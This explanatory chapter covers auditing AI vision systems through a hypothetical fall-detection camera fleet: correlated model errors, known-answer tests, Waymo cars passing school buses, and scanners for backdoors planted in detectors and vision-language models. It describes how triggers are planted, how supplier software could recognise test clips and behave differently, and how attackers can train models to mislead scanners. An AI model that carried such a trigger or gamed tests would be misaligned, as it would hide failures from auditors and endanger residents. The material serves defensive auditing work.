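Most of the recent evidence about AI models comes from text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may not be better checks on each other.

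Their measure wouldn't help with fall detectors, which have only two possible verdicts, so two detectors that are both wrong about the same footage always give the same verdict. The remaining question is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 models from five families on the task of judging whether statements were true. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to estimate whether a statement is true. They then counted how often two models' probes both accepted a false statement.

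Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. False agreement barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% of false statements with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models have different makers.

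The result may not carry over to a system that rarely makes errors. These probes were typically wrong on about a fifth of the false statements, so much of their false agreement came from chance, and lowering the correlation couldn't remove that part. When errors are rare, nearly all false agreement comes from correlation. Lowering $r$ from 0.36 to 0.26 without raising either error rate would then cut false agreement by more than a quarter.

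### Measurements on images

Researchers who compare image models often use a measure called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often that would happen if their errors were independent, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for two equally accurate models, $\kappa$ can be read as a rate of copying. A value of 0.3 would result if one model copied the other on 30% of images and judged the rest independently. At equal accuracy, $\kappa$ also equals $r$. If both models have 10% error rates, they both err on $0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 1\% = 3.7\%$ of images, which matches the earlier result.

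Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who introduced the error consistency measure in 2020, found that image networks of different designs made very similar errors. Copies of one network also share many errors. For the two copies described earlier, each right 90% of the time, the correlation between their errors is 0.44 if there are only two possible verdicts.

In the brain-scan study, all five monitoring networks repeated 23% of the commercial detector's errors, despite their different designs. If the networks' errors had been independent, all five would have repeated only 1% of the detector's errors, even if each network had been wrong on 40% of scans.

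Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also share weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's answer changed. Six models tended to ignore the blurring on the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between models in the same family and 0.37 between models in different ones. These correlations measure how little the models used the image, not whether they made the same errors, but Zhang also gives six examples where three models were all wrong with more than 99% confidence.

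In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, to follow a wire in a drawing and list the coloured dots on it. None reached 80% accuracy, while people were right at least 98% of the time on a similar task with a spiral. In 40% to 54% of failures, the model started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one. The models therefore tend to make the same kind of mistake, though not necessarily on the same drawings.

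The correlation depends on the models and the images, so a company should measure its own rather than borrow one from these studies. That takes many labelled mistakes. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the 95% interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide, and that many published differences between image models were too small to be statistically significant. The fleet's 2,000 consenting households have 730 known falls a year, so if both models run in those homes, the company could estimate a correlation of 0.3 to within about 0.09.

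### Where shared mistakes come from

Redundant models can share mistakes because some images are hard. Suppose one fall in ten happens partly behind furniture, and two detectors each miss 55% of those falls and 5% of the others. Each detector then misses 10% of all falls. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, 3.25% of falls are missed by both detectors, because the mistakes cluster on the partly hidden falls. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, although neither model has influenced the other. Ambiguous scenes can make mistakes cluster in the same way.

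Redundant models can share mistakes because they were trained on the same data. If two companies train on the same public collection and it contains no wheelchairs, both models may fail in care homes. Both can also learn the same mistake from wrong labels in the collection.

Two products may even share an image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns the picture into numbers for the language part. If the encoder loses a detail, neither product can recover it. A behaviour planted in the encoder could also end up in both. Hong and colleagues found that in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the information needed to stay on the right wire was already weaker inside the encoder when other wires were nearby. But Zhang's results suggest that changing the encoder won't always help. In that study, the encoders usually registered the blurring, and the information was lost later, before the model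 answered.

Redundant models may depend on the same camera. If a curtain covers the lens, two models with different designs, makers and training data will both report an empty room, even if somebody is lying on the floor.

### Choosing models that work differently

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict shared mistakes than comparing the models' makers. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair's answers had in common by compressing them together. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests. When five models voted, groups chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and the measure relies on long written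 answers, which a fall detector doesn't produce.

### Checking for contradictions

The company can run another check if its cameras can answer questions. It can ask two questions, exactly one of which has the answer yes, such as "Is anyone on the floor?" and "Is the floor free of people?" A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. If two models answer yes to both questions for the same image, they share a mistake, and the company can prove this without labeling the image.

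Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which two models both accept a statement and its opposite the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite statements and both accept the false statement in 10 pairs. In 6 of those, both also accept the true statement, so the auditor knows they share an error. In the other 4, both accept only the false statement, so their answers are consistent and look just like correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues proved that an auditor can't determine how common these consistent errors are from unlabelled verdicts without further assumptions.

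In tests on text, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check proved between 30% and 78% of their false agreements wrong, depending on the dataset. It finds fewer in models trained to answer consistently, even if those models are wrong just as often. The questions also have to be true opposites. "Is anyone on the floor?" and "Is anyone standing?" wouldn't work, because both answers could be yes in a room with two people.

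Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal numbers to find the other shared errors. The detector ranked the statements that the models agreed on by how suspicious they were. In the top 10%, 31% to 48% of the statements were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The detector needed labels for training and was much less accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on.

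A company could also show one model several versions of an image and check that the answer stays the same. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested this by drawing the same data as eight charts in different styles. They proved that agreement guarantees a correct majority answer only if the model's errors are spread over several wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so even unanimous agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When they trained a model on its own majority answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs, although earlier work on natural images had reported gains. A camera company should therefore be careful about retraining its models on answers that nobody has checked.

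### Using time and other sensors

Images from one camera also have to be consistent over time, because a person can't vanish from the middle of a room. If the pipeline detects a resident beside the bed at 9:12 and then reports an empty room for three hours, but a sensor on the only door shows that it stayed closed, the pipeline has probably missed someone who is still there. This check can reveal a fall that both models missed, and the camera needs to store only positions and times.

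Suppose the check finds half of the 5.6 daily falls that both models miss at a correlation of 0.3, and wrongly flags one home in 1,000 each day. The company would make about 103 phone calls a day and find about 3 extra falls, which is a lot for the effort compared with searching silent verdicts at random. The check would fail if the resident fell before the camera detected them, and it would work poorly in a home where visitors come and go. It also can't tell whether a person who stays in view has fallen or is exercising on the floor.

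A different kind of sensor can help with problems that affect every camera model. Radar, for example, works in the dark. Suppose a radar detector misses 40% of falls, twice as many as the second camera model, but its misses are independent of the first model's. The radar would expose 6 of the first model's 10 daily misses, while the second camera model exposes 4.4 if its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's.

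The company would also have to investigate the radar's false alarms, which would number about 14,400 a day across the fleet if the radar wrongly reported a fall once in 10,000 verdicts. The radar might also share some of the camera's mistakes, since both can confuse a slow slide off a chair with sitting down.

### Who noticed Waymo's cars passing school buses

People make different mistakes from models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a range of image models on the same kinds of heavy distortion. Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, even though the best models roughly matched or beat the best people in accuracy. An outside observer may also have another viewpoint and a separate record of events, as with Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

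American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign on the side of the bus, is out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

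The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, and police confirm each violation on video before fining the driver (School Transportation News, *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*). After the Atlanta incident, the district's police went back through their footage and found Waymo cars passing the buses. None of the bus drivers had reported them, an assistant police chief told Fox 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). By 24 November the district had documented 19 incidents, according to an email from the regulator to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

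Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its own monitoring also picked up an incident on 22 September, and that its engineers investigated a rise in such events in October. They found that the cars had detected the buses and were stopping or had already stopped, but a software release from August had changed how the system predicted what other vehicles would do. The system sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. A second bus-detection model would also have detected the bus, so comparing the two models' outputs would not have revealed the error.

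Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and said it believed they now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin district reported five more incidents that month after the company said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the district had recorded 23 in all by late January.

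In one of the later incidents, a remote worker gave the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The bus's own cameras were independent of both the car's software and the worker's judgement.

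Such cameras can show that a fix hasn't ended the problem, but a count of incidents doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. School Transportation News reports about 8,000 illegal passes by all drivers in Austin between mid-August and 10 February. A fair comparison would require data on how often each group met a stopped bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

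## Inserting test cases with known answers

Missed falls are hard to count mainly because nobody knows when they happen. An auditor can avoid this problem by creating the falls. In a known-answer test, the auditor inserts a case with a known correct verdict into live operation, then checks whether the pipeline reports that verdict. The auditor needs only the pipeline's verdict, so nobody has to look at a household's footage.

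Suppose the fall-detection company pays actors to fall 300 times in front of its cameras, and the pipeline reports 270 of the falls. The pipeline's sensitivity for staged falls is then 90%, with a 95% interval from about 86% to 93%. Staff would have to review about 432 million random images to find 300 real falls, which would take 120,000 hours at one second per image.

Known-answer tests also reveal a decline quickly. If the fleet's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the change would be hard to see in a day's alerts, but the pipeline would report only about 210 of 300 staged falls instead of 270. A difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

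### Three places to insert a fall

An actor who falls in front of a real camera tests the whole pipeline, from the lens to the alert. However, actors are expensive and need access to people's homes, so the company could test only a small share of its cameras this way.

Software on the camera could instead draw a person lying on the floor into the current image of the room, run the models on the edited image and then delete it. The company could do this in every home, with the home's own furniture in the background. But the drawn figure hasn't passed through the lens, so if the lens were foggy, the room would look blurred and the figure sharp.

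The camera could also replace its own image with a stored clip of a fall. Every camera would then receive exactly the same test, which makes it easy to compare results before and after a software update. (Hospitals use standard sets of scans in a similar way.) A stored clip skips the lens, the sensor and the home, so the three methods differ in which faults they can reveal:

| Fault | Actor in the home | Drawn figure | Stored clip |
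|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain over the lens | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Room too dark | Yes | Only if the software darkens the figure to match | No |
| Update that makes the models worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Fictional weapons in airport X-ray images

Many airports already insert test cases into real images, but to test human security screeners. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to spot it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

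On-screen messages prevent the fictional weapons from causing real emergencies. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners see a message when they find a projected item or fail to respond to it in time. They see a different message if they report a threat in an image to which the system added nothing, so staff know that the alarm could be real.

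A screener's hit rate is the share of projected items they find. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with a low hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the airport's test images looked, and at least 12 screeners rated each image.

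The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic. Some contained visible errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

Unrealistic images should generally be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find. The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those with high hit rates also tend to do well in a separate certification test. A camera company could likewise trust drawn figures more for comparing two versions of its software than for estimating how many falls the software misses.

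Some airport systems combine the images of the weapon and the bag in advance, so that staff can check each result for errors. But the bag on the screen then isn't the one on the belt, so this works only where screeners can't see the real bag. The company would face a similar choice between stored clips, which staff can check, and drawn figures, which match the actual room.

A model might also react to artefacts that no person would notice, such as slightly sharper edges around the drawn figure. The company could check for this by using the same software to draw in people who are standing or sitting. If the model reports falls for those too, it is probably reacting to the editing rather than to the person's position.

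A testing programme also depends on somebody collecting the results. In 2016, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some American airports had not reported their projection results to the national authorities between 2009 and 2014. GAO attributed this partly to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. The Transportation Security Administration had concluded that the pass rates from one of its covert tests, in which role players went through airport security, were unreliable.

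### Volunteers in front of police cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a face doesn't match, the system deletes it automatically, according to Essex Police. The force publishes the number of faces its cameras scanned and the number of correct and incorrect alerts. At one deployment, for example, the cameras scanned 25,570 faces and the system raised 11 alerts, all correct. These figures don't show how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert.

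*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test that measured such misses, which the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran for the police. In the summer of 2022, researchers sent 401 extras and police cadets into the crowds at five police deployments of facial recognition in London and Cardiff. Each volunteer was asked to walk past the cameras ten times and have a barcode scanned each time, so the researchers knew how often the system should have recognised them. The volunteers made 3,988 of these walks, among roughly 132,000 passers-by.

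The researchers kept the volunteers off the live watchlist to avoid interrupting the police operation. They saved the video and later ran it through the software with the volunteers' photos on a test watchlist. To count false matches, they ran it again without those photos, so any match with a volunteer had to be wrong. The police had to keep 34.5 hours of video that also showed the public, so a company that must delete its images at once couldn't use this design.

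The software, made by the Japanese company NEC, recognised the volunteers 89% of the time, compared with about 72% for older versions in earlier trials. The rate was 83% for people under 20. Mansfield attributes the lower rate partly to crowding, because all the volunteers under 18 came on the busiest day and taller people sometimes hid them from the camera.

The National Physical Laboratory later ran the same video through software from Corsight, the supplier to Essex Police. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) also reports a recognition rate of 89% at a match threshold of 55, the setting Essex Police uses. The rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments.

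Ten walks by one person are less informative than one walk each by ten people. The laboratory allowed for this by calculating a separate rate for each volunteer and averaging the rates. The standard error was 0.9 percentage points, nearly twice what it would have been if all 3,988 walks had been independent. If 30 actors each performed ten of the fleet's 300 staged falls, the uncertainty might also roughly double, from about ±3 percentage points to about ±6.

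The volunteers were probably easier to recognise than many wanted people. The researchers told them to walk normally but not look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The weather was sunny, and the watchlist photos were good portraits taken the same day. By contrast, Essex Police found that poor-quality images in its system had caused false alerts.

### Two tests of Essex Police's software

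In the first half of 2025, the University of Cambridge also tested the Corsight system for Essex Police, using paid actors and the force's own cameras. At the same threshold of 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The gap of 39 percentage points is far larger than the 9-point range between deployments in the laboratory's test. A slightly different threshold wouldn't explain it, because the laboratory measured 83% even at a much stricter setting of 63. The stored video came from other forces' cameras, so testing with it couldn't detect a problem with the Essex cameras or their positions. Such a problem may explain the gap, but the software version or the actors' behaviour could also have differed. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record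 that the local ethics committee advised the force to bring both research teams together to find out why their results differed.

If its tests disagreed this much, the company wouldn't know whether the fleet was missing 11 falls a day or 49. It could investigate by recording consenting actors staging falls in front of its own cameras, then replaying the recordings through the models. If the models detected the falls in the replay but not live, the live system was probably mishandling the images. If they missed the same falls both times, the cause would more likely be the models or the images.

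Essex Police paused its deployments after the Cambridge test, and Corsight changed its software. The force now considers a threshold of 55 fair and plans to keep checking this by reviewing correct alerts and their outcomes, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It resumed deployments in April 2026, and Corsight has since announced no false matches among 353,000 scanned faces (Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*). Neither the force's reviews nor Corsight's figure can show whether the system still misses half the people on the watchlist, so the force would have to repeat the test with actors to find out.

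### Staged, synthetic and real falls

Staged falls may be easier to detect than real ones. In the earlier example, one fall in ten happens partly behind furniture, and a detector misses 55% of those and 5% of the others. If the actors always fall in full view, the company will measure a sensitivity of 95%. If 30 of the 300 staged falls happen partly behind furniture, it will measure about 90%, which is the detector's true sensitivity.

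The company can plan for furniture and dim lighting, but it may not know every way real falls differ from staged ones. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on each of seven collections of staged falls, then tested each model on other clips from its own collection and on videos of genuine accidents. Sensitivity dropped from 91.2% on staged falls to 51.1% on genuine ones for the model trained on the largest collection, and from 100% to 56.8% for another model.

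These drops are only partly due to acting. The genuine accidents also happened in unfamiliar places, some of them outdoors, and the camera was often moving. Sensitivity in an elderly person's living room could therefore be well above 51%.

Schneider and colleagues also tested two general vision-language models without training them on any of the clips. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, named the right activity in 67.6% of clips made by a video generator but in only 45.4% of the real clips. A company that tested this model only on synthetic clips would have overestimated its accuracy on real ones by about 22 percentage points.

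However, staged falls were not always easier to detect. Qwen3-VL-8B did worse on six of the seven staged collections than on the genuine accidents, measured by a score that combines sensitivity with the share of reported falls that are real. This comparison is rough because the score also depends on how common falls are in each collection. Still, a company can't estimate performance on real falls by subtracting a fixed number of points from its staged result.

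The largest gap was in recognising people who stay on the ground after a fall. The model trained on the largest staged collection recognised 92% of them in staged clips and 10% in genuine ones. Actors usually get up immediately, so staged collections contain few examples of people who can't. For the fleet, those people most need help, so some actors should stay on the floor for several minutes.

Synthetic clips can show people lying on the floor for as long as the tester likes, but they have their own errors. The video generator tended to show people smiling as they fell, until Schneider and colleagues prompted it to show startled or panicked expressions. They also checked all 12,000 clips and replaced those with implausible movements or other visible faults.

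Comparing staged falls with real ones is the best way to find out how misleading the staged ones are. America's aviation regulator planned a similar test for airport screeners, using real and projected threats (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). The company could make the comparison in its 2,000 consenting households. If the pipeline caught 95% of the staged falls there but only 90% of the real ones, it would be missing 10% of real falls, twice the rate the staged test suggested. The company could then correct the results of later staged tests, as long as the relationship between the two rates stayed the same.

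### When a supplier knows the test

Reusing test data makes results comparable. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the volunteers' data from 2022 to test software from Cognitec and Idemia. But if a supplier obtained the test data, it could train its model on them, and the model could score higher without recognising more people in the street.

An auditor can check whether a supplier has tuned its software to the test by recording 600 staged falls, giving the supplier 300 chosen at random, and keeping the rest secret. If the next version of the software detects 291 of the released clips (97%) but only 264 of the secret ones (88%), the supplier has probably tuned it to the test. The choice must be random because otherwise the secret clips might just be harder.

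A supplier might be able to recognise test clips without having copies of them. Schneider and colleagues compared embeddings from three models and found that staged, synthetic and genuine videos formed largely separate groups. Software could use such differences to detect a test and, for example, send the image to a better model. The auditor can find out how easy this would be by training a classifier to tell test images from ordinary ones, using embeddings if the images are gone. If the classifier succeeds, the supplier's software could also detect the tests.

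### Stopping test alerts without revealing the test

If the company inserts 300 falls without telling anyone, carers may receive about 270 false emergency alerts. But a "test" label on the images would let the software recognise them as tests. The auditor should keep a separate list of the cameras and times used for the tests, which the company's server checks only after the pipeline has classified the footage. The server can then stop the alert and record the result.

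The camera must also run its models on the original image. Otherwise, if the resident really fell during the test, the drawn figure or stored clip could hide the fall, and the server would stop the only alert. The company should remove test alerts from its daily totals, because adding 270 to the usual 1,530 would look like a sudden change in the fleet.

If the company stops the alert, it can't check whether the message would have reached a carer's phone. For some of the actors' falls, it could send the alert to carers who have agreed to take part but haven't been told the date.

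## Finding planted behaviours

The company's 300 staged falls would reveal a planted behaviour only if its trigger happened to be in the room. In the fleet's model, the trigger is the printed cushion, which makes the model answer "no fall". Without the cushion, the model catches 90% of falls, as an untampered model would, so both would get the same score in the company's tests.

The fleet's first model is an object detector that finds people in the image by drawing a box around each object it recognises and labelling it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how a trigger can make a detector mislabel an object, miss one, or report one that isn't there. The company should worry most about missed people, because nobody investigates when the system reports nothing.

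### How a planted behaviour gets in

An attacker can add images to the training data that show the trigger with a wrong label, so that the model learns to connect the two. An attacker can also publish a base model that already contains the behaviour. Many companies download base models and train them further on their own images, which may not remove the behaviour. Updates are a risk too, because a supplier may replace a model that passed an audit with one that nobody has examined.

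IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, studied planted behaviours in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single organisation can realistically vet all the outside data and models it relies on. They also warn that insiders can tamper with data or models more easily than outsiders can.

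An auditor's access to a model depends on the supplier. A company that trained its own model has the training data and the weights (the numbers the model learned from that data), while one that downloaded a model has only the weights. If the supplier keeps the model on its own servers, the auditor can only send it images and read the verdicts.

### Why accuracy tests miss it

If a trigger appears in one of the fleet's 144 million verdicts each day, a team that reviews 10,000 random verdicts a day will come across it about once every 39 years.

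The cushion is in view much more often. In five homes, it could appear in the images behind 7,200 verdicts a day, so the team would see it about every other day. But almost all of those images show a quiet room, for which "no fall" is correct. The planted behaviour matters only when somebody falls while the cushion is in view, which happens about once in 200 days across the five homes. A random sample would include one of those falls about once in 7,900 years. Even then, the reviewer would see a single missed fall and have no particular reason to blame the cushion.

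### Searching for a pattern that flips verdicts

An auditor who has the weights can search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, was an early method for image classifiers and needs only the model and some clean images. For each possible verdict $t$, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model answer $t$ whatever the image shows. It does this by minimising

$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\; t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1,$$

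where $p$ is the pattern and the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the pattern covers. The first term is small when the model $f$ answers $t$ on the altered images, and the second penalises large patterns.

A planted behaviour gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's chosen verdict, so the pattern for that verdict should be unusually small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method measures this. With $L_t$ for the size of the pattern for verdict $t$, the anomaly index is

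$$\frac{\lvert L_t - \text{median}(L) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Say a model distinguishes seven activities, and the search finds patterns of 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 22 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5, so the smallest pattern has an index of 10.5, far above the usual limit of 2.

This comparison can't work for a model with only two verdicts, such as "fall" and "no fall". The two patterns' sizes are always equally far from their median, so the index is 0.67 however small one pattern is. The company would have to compare the patterns with those from models it knows to be clean.

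Neural Cleanse also makes mistakes when there are more classes. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that it can flag a class that nobody has tampered with. In one case, the pattern it found for "airplane" looked like an actual airplane, so the model's response to it was correct. The search can also get stuck and miss a simple patch, the kind of trigger it was designed to find. TrojAI researchers showed that an attacker can train a model to mislead searches of this kind.

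Object detectors are harder to search because one image can contain many boxes, and the trigger may affect any of them. According to Reese and colleagues, older scanners averaged 50 hours per detector, but TrojAI's limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of objects an attacker most likely wanted the model to confuse. It then places a pattern near an object, adjusts it for a few steps, and continues only with the boxes where the model's confidence in the wrong answer is highest. Finally, it checks how often the pattern works and how confident the model is when it does.

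ODSCAN was tested on 594 object detectors, 304 of them clean, and was right about 94% of the time on whether a detector had a planted behaviour. Scanners adapted from image classification were right 61% of the time, not much better than guessing.

### Classifying models by their weights

Another TrojAI method examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. Its developers trained a simple classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The software subtracts a reference model's weights from those of each model, puts the differences on a common scale and selects up to 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups. The classifier then gives each new model a score.

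TrojAI evaluated such scores by the AUC, the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The percentages in brackets are rough estimates of the share of backdoored models each method would catch at a 5% false alarm rate, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Models tested | Best trigger search | Weight classifier |
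|---|---|---|
| Street-sign classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 (45%) | 0.99 (95%) |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 (80%) | 0.96 (80%) |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 (67%) | 0.52 (6%) |

The weight classifier did very well until the last test, where it was almost useless. The 2022 object detectors had only two designs and one source of images, while the 2023 ones were more varied, so a classifier trained on one kind of model may fail on another. It also needs many examples, such as the 144 training models in the first object-detector test. The fall-detection company is unlikely to have that many versions of its supplier's model, with half of them deliberately backdoored.

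Trigger search held up better, but false alarms would still be a problem for anyone who scans many models. If one downloaded model in 1,000 has a planted behaviour, a scan that catches 80% of such models with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 62 clean models for each one it catches. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate a model but weak evidence that somebody tampered with it.

### Models that describe what they see

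Scanners also exist for vision-language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, tested one called AMDET on 3,600 such models, some backdoored and some clean. It doesn't require the training data or knowledge of the trigger, and one scan takes about five minutes on a single graphics card. Its F1 score, which combines the share of backdoored models found with the share of flags that are correct, was 89.9%. If both shares were 90% and half the models were clean, the scanner would wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones.

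The team also found backdoor-like features that nobody had planted in OpenAI's official version of CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text. AMDET is meant to filter out such cases by examining how the model's error changes around the suspicious feature.

Reese and colleagues call these features natural trojans. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most cows in its training pictures are in fields. Natural trojans caused persistent false alarms in TrojAI. For the fleet, though, a pattern that reliably stops a model from detecting people is dangerous whether or not somebody planted it, so the company should fix it.

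*HalluProbe* (2026) looks for backdoors using the tendency of vision-language models to mention things that aren't in the picture. Training on poisoned data can bias a model so strongly towards the attacker's chosen words that it uses them without any visual evidence. *HalluProbe* encourages such inventions, counts the invented words and measures the gap between the two most frequent. For example, a clean model might invent "chair" 60 times and "table" 55 times, a gap of 5, while a backdoored model might invent the attacker's word 200 times and "chair" 60 times, a gap of 140. The method might miss a behaviour that makes the model leave something out, such as a person on the floor, because there may be no invented word to count.

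### Triggers that have to work in a real room

An attacker who can't alter the digital image has to put an object, such as a cushion, in front of the camera. A cushion that is 90 pixels wide at two metres is 30 pixels wide at six, and it may be tilted, in shadow or partly under a blanket. *DETOUR* (2026), which uses a mug as its example, aims for triggers that work at any size and orientation.

This requirement can help the auditor, because a trigger that works from many angles also has to work for many slightly different patterns, so the model must differ from a clean one on more images. An analysis in the TrojAI report links this kind of robustness to easier detection. However, an attacker can also train the model to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger. In many such cases, ODSCAN's reconstructed patterns worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and patterns found in clean models can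 also work more than half the time. A trigger that is an everyday object, such as a mug, may be even harder to find, because the model could be reacting to mugs in general and not to one arrangement of pixels.

An auditor can test a suspicious pattern in 160 versions, combining five sizes, eight angles and four light levels. If most versions trigger the failure, the company can print the pattern, put it in a test room and have an actor fall 20 times with it in view and 20 times without. If the pipeline detects 18 of the falls without the pattern but only one with it, the pattern is a danger in people's homes.

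### Checking internal activity while the camera runs

Some methods check incoming images for the trigger. A camera can run this check on each image before deleting it, so nobody has to see the footage.

One TrojAI method compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an image, with those for a set of clean reference images. A second network learns from known backdoored models which differences are suspicious. With one reference image, it sorted clean and triggered images correctly 81% of the time, and with 300 it reached 90%. Reese and colleagues report two ways of using it on street-sign classifiers:

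| | Reject suspicious images | Correct the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that still worked | 20% | 7% |
| Accuracy on clean images, backdoored models | 84% | 96% |
| Accuracy on clean images, clean models | 91% | 98% |

Correcting the activations was better on every measure, but both versions required backdoored models for training, and a new kind of trigger might produce different activity.

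A simpler check, called dropout, switches off random parts of the network and reruns the image, for example five times. If the model's confidence hardly changes, a trigger may be dominating the result. Other checks measure which parts of the image influenced the result most, but Reese and colleagues warn that these may not work for object detectors, where a trigger often doesn't stand out. For some detectors, the auditor can compare two stages of the same model. If the first stage marks a region as containing an object and the second repeatedly finds nothing there, the model may be suppressing an object.

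Any of these checks would need an extremely low false alarm rate if used across the fleet. If a check flagged one clean image in 1,000, it would flag 144,000 a day. The cameras could pass those images to a larger model before deleting them, but the company couldn't follow up that many by phone.

### Comparing models of separate origin

A second fall detector with different training data and weights is unlikely to react to the same cushion. When somebody falls beside the cushion, the first detector will output "no fall" and the second, which catches 80% of falls, will usually output "fall". Comparing the two doesn't help if both contain the same backdoored image encoder.

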